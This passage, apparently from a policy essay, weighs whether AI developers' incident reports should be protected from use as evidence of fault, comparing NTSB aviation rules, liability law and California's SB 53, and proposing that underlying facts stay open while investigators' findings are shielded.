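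In American aviation, controllers and pilots give the NTSB detailed interviews even though the agency may publish them and lawyers may read them. These witnesses do not need complete protection to talk. It may be enough that the interviewer cannot punish them, or that their employer would look worse if they refused.

The second premise is true only if someone acts on what they learn. The FAA did not act on its own data about close encounters near Washington, and OpenAI's leaders handled the July outage without understanding the signs that another team had seen in May. More candour would not have helped much in either case unless the information had reached people able and willing to intervene.

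Outsiders depend heavily on developers to tell them what happened. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use. Fifteen already had commercial technology behind them, but they were ready only if the company running the model cooperated. Developers' candour therefore matters a good deal, even if it cannot prevent an incident on its own.

### Whether AI has enough other pressure

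Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not automatically follow, because protecting reports from use as evidence of fault also makes it harder to hold a careless company responsible. That drawback is acceptable in aviation because other institutions enforce safety duties. The FAA can fine an airline, suspend a pilot's certificate or ground an aircraft without using the NTSB's report as evidence of fault.

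Victims of air accidents also have strong legal rights. On most international flights, the Montreal Convention of 1999 makes an airline liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident without proof of fault, up to roughly $200,000 per passenger. Above that amount, the airline avoids liability only if it proves that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely responsible. A family may therefore lose little if it cannot quote the NTSB's conclusions in court.

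AI developers face fewer such checks. In the United States, they do not need a licence to train or test a model. The Hugging Face incident probably fell outside California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If lawmakers protected developers' reports before creating stronger duties, they could remove one of the main pressures on these companies and get little in return.

Lawsuits create real but uneven pressure. California is relying on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, a legal claim over conduct that endangers the community. Nobody knows yet whether a court will accept either claim. The intrusion apparently did little damage to Hugging Face's customers, so few people would have grounds to sue for compensation.

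### Protecting the report while keeping the facts open

One reply to this objection is to copy the American split between facts and analysis. Courts could use the logs, transcripts, prompts, alert records and model settings, but could not use the investigators' findings, statement of causes or recommendations to prove fault. A victim's lawyers would have to make their own case from the same evidence.

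The alert of 27 June shows how this might work:

| Material | Use in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| The alert, its time and what it detected | Open |
| Messages that the on-call staff wrote that day | Open, with private information removed |
| The responders' advice to continue the test | Open, because it is a fact about what they did |
| Later interviews in which staff explain that advice | Disputed, because Annex 13 would restrict them but the NTSB might publish them |
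| An investigator's finding that the advice contributed to the intrusion | Protected |

Interviews, in the fourth row, are the hardest case because they are the best source for why people acted as they did, but also where fear of liability does the most harm. A law could bar the use of an interview against the person who gave it while still allowing courts to question that person separately. Staff would still run some risk, because lawyers could learn from their answers which questions to ask.

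Copying the NTSB's rule word for word would also leave OpenAI exposed to the two November lawsuits, because neither is a standard claim for damages. California is seeking an injunction, civil penalties and other remedies, and the non-profit groups want an injunction. A broader rule would give developers more confidence to speak openly, but it would also make it harder for states to stop dangerous practices. Lawmakers would have to choose between these aims without guidance from the American model.

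Who writes the report also matters. Congress protected reports by a public agency that decides for itself what to investigate. If a developer's own report had the same protection, the company could put its most damaging admissions in the protected part by calling them analysis. Protection is easier to defend for a report by independent investigators, if the developer has preserved the underlying records and given the investigators full access to them. The protection should lapse if the developer knowingly misled the investigators.
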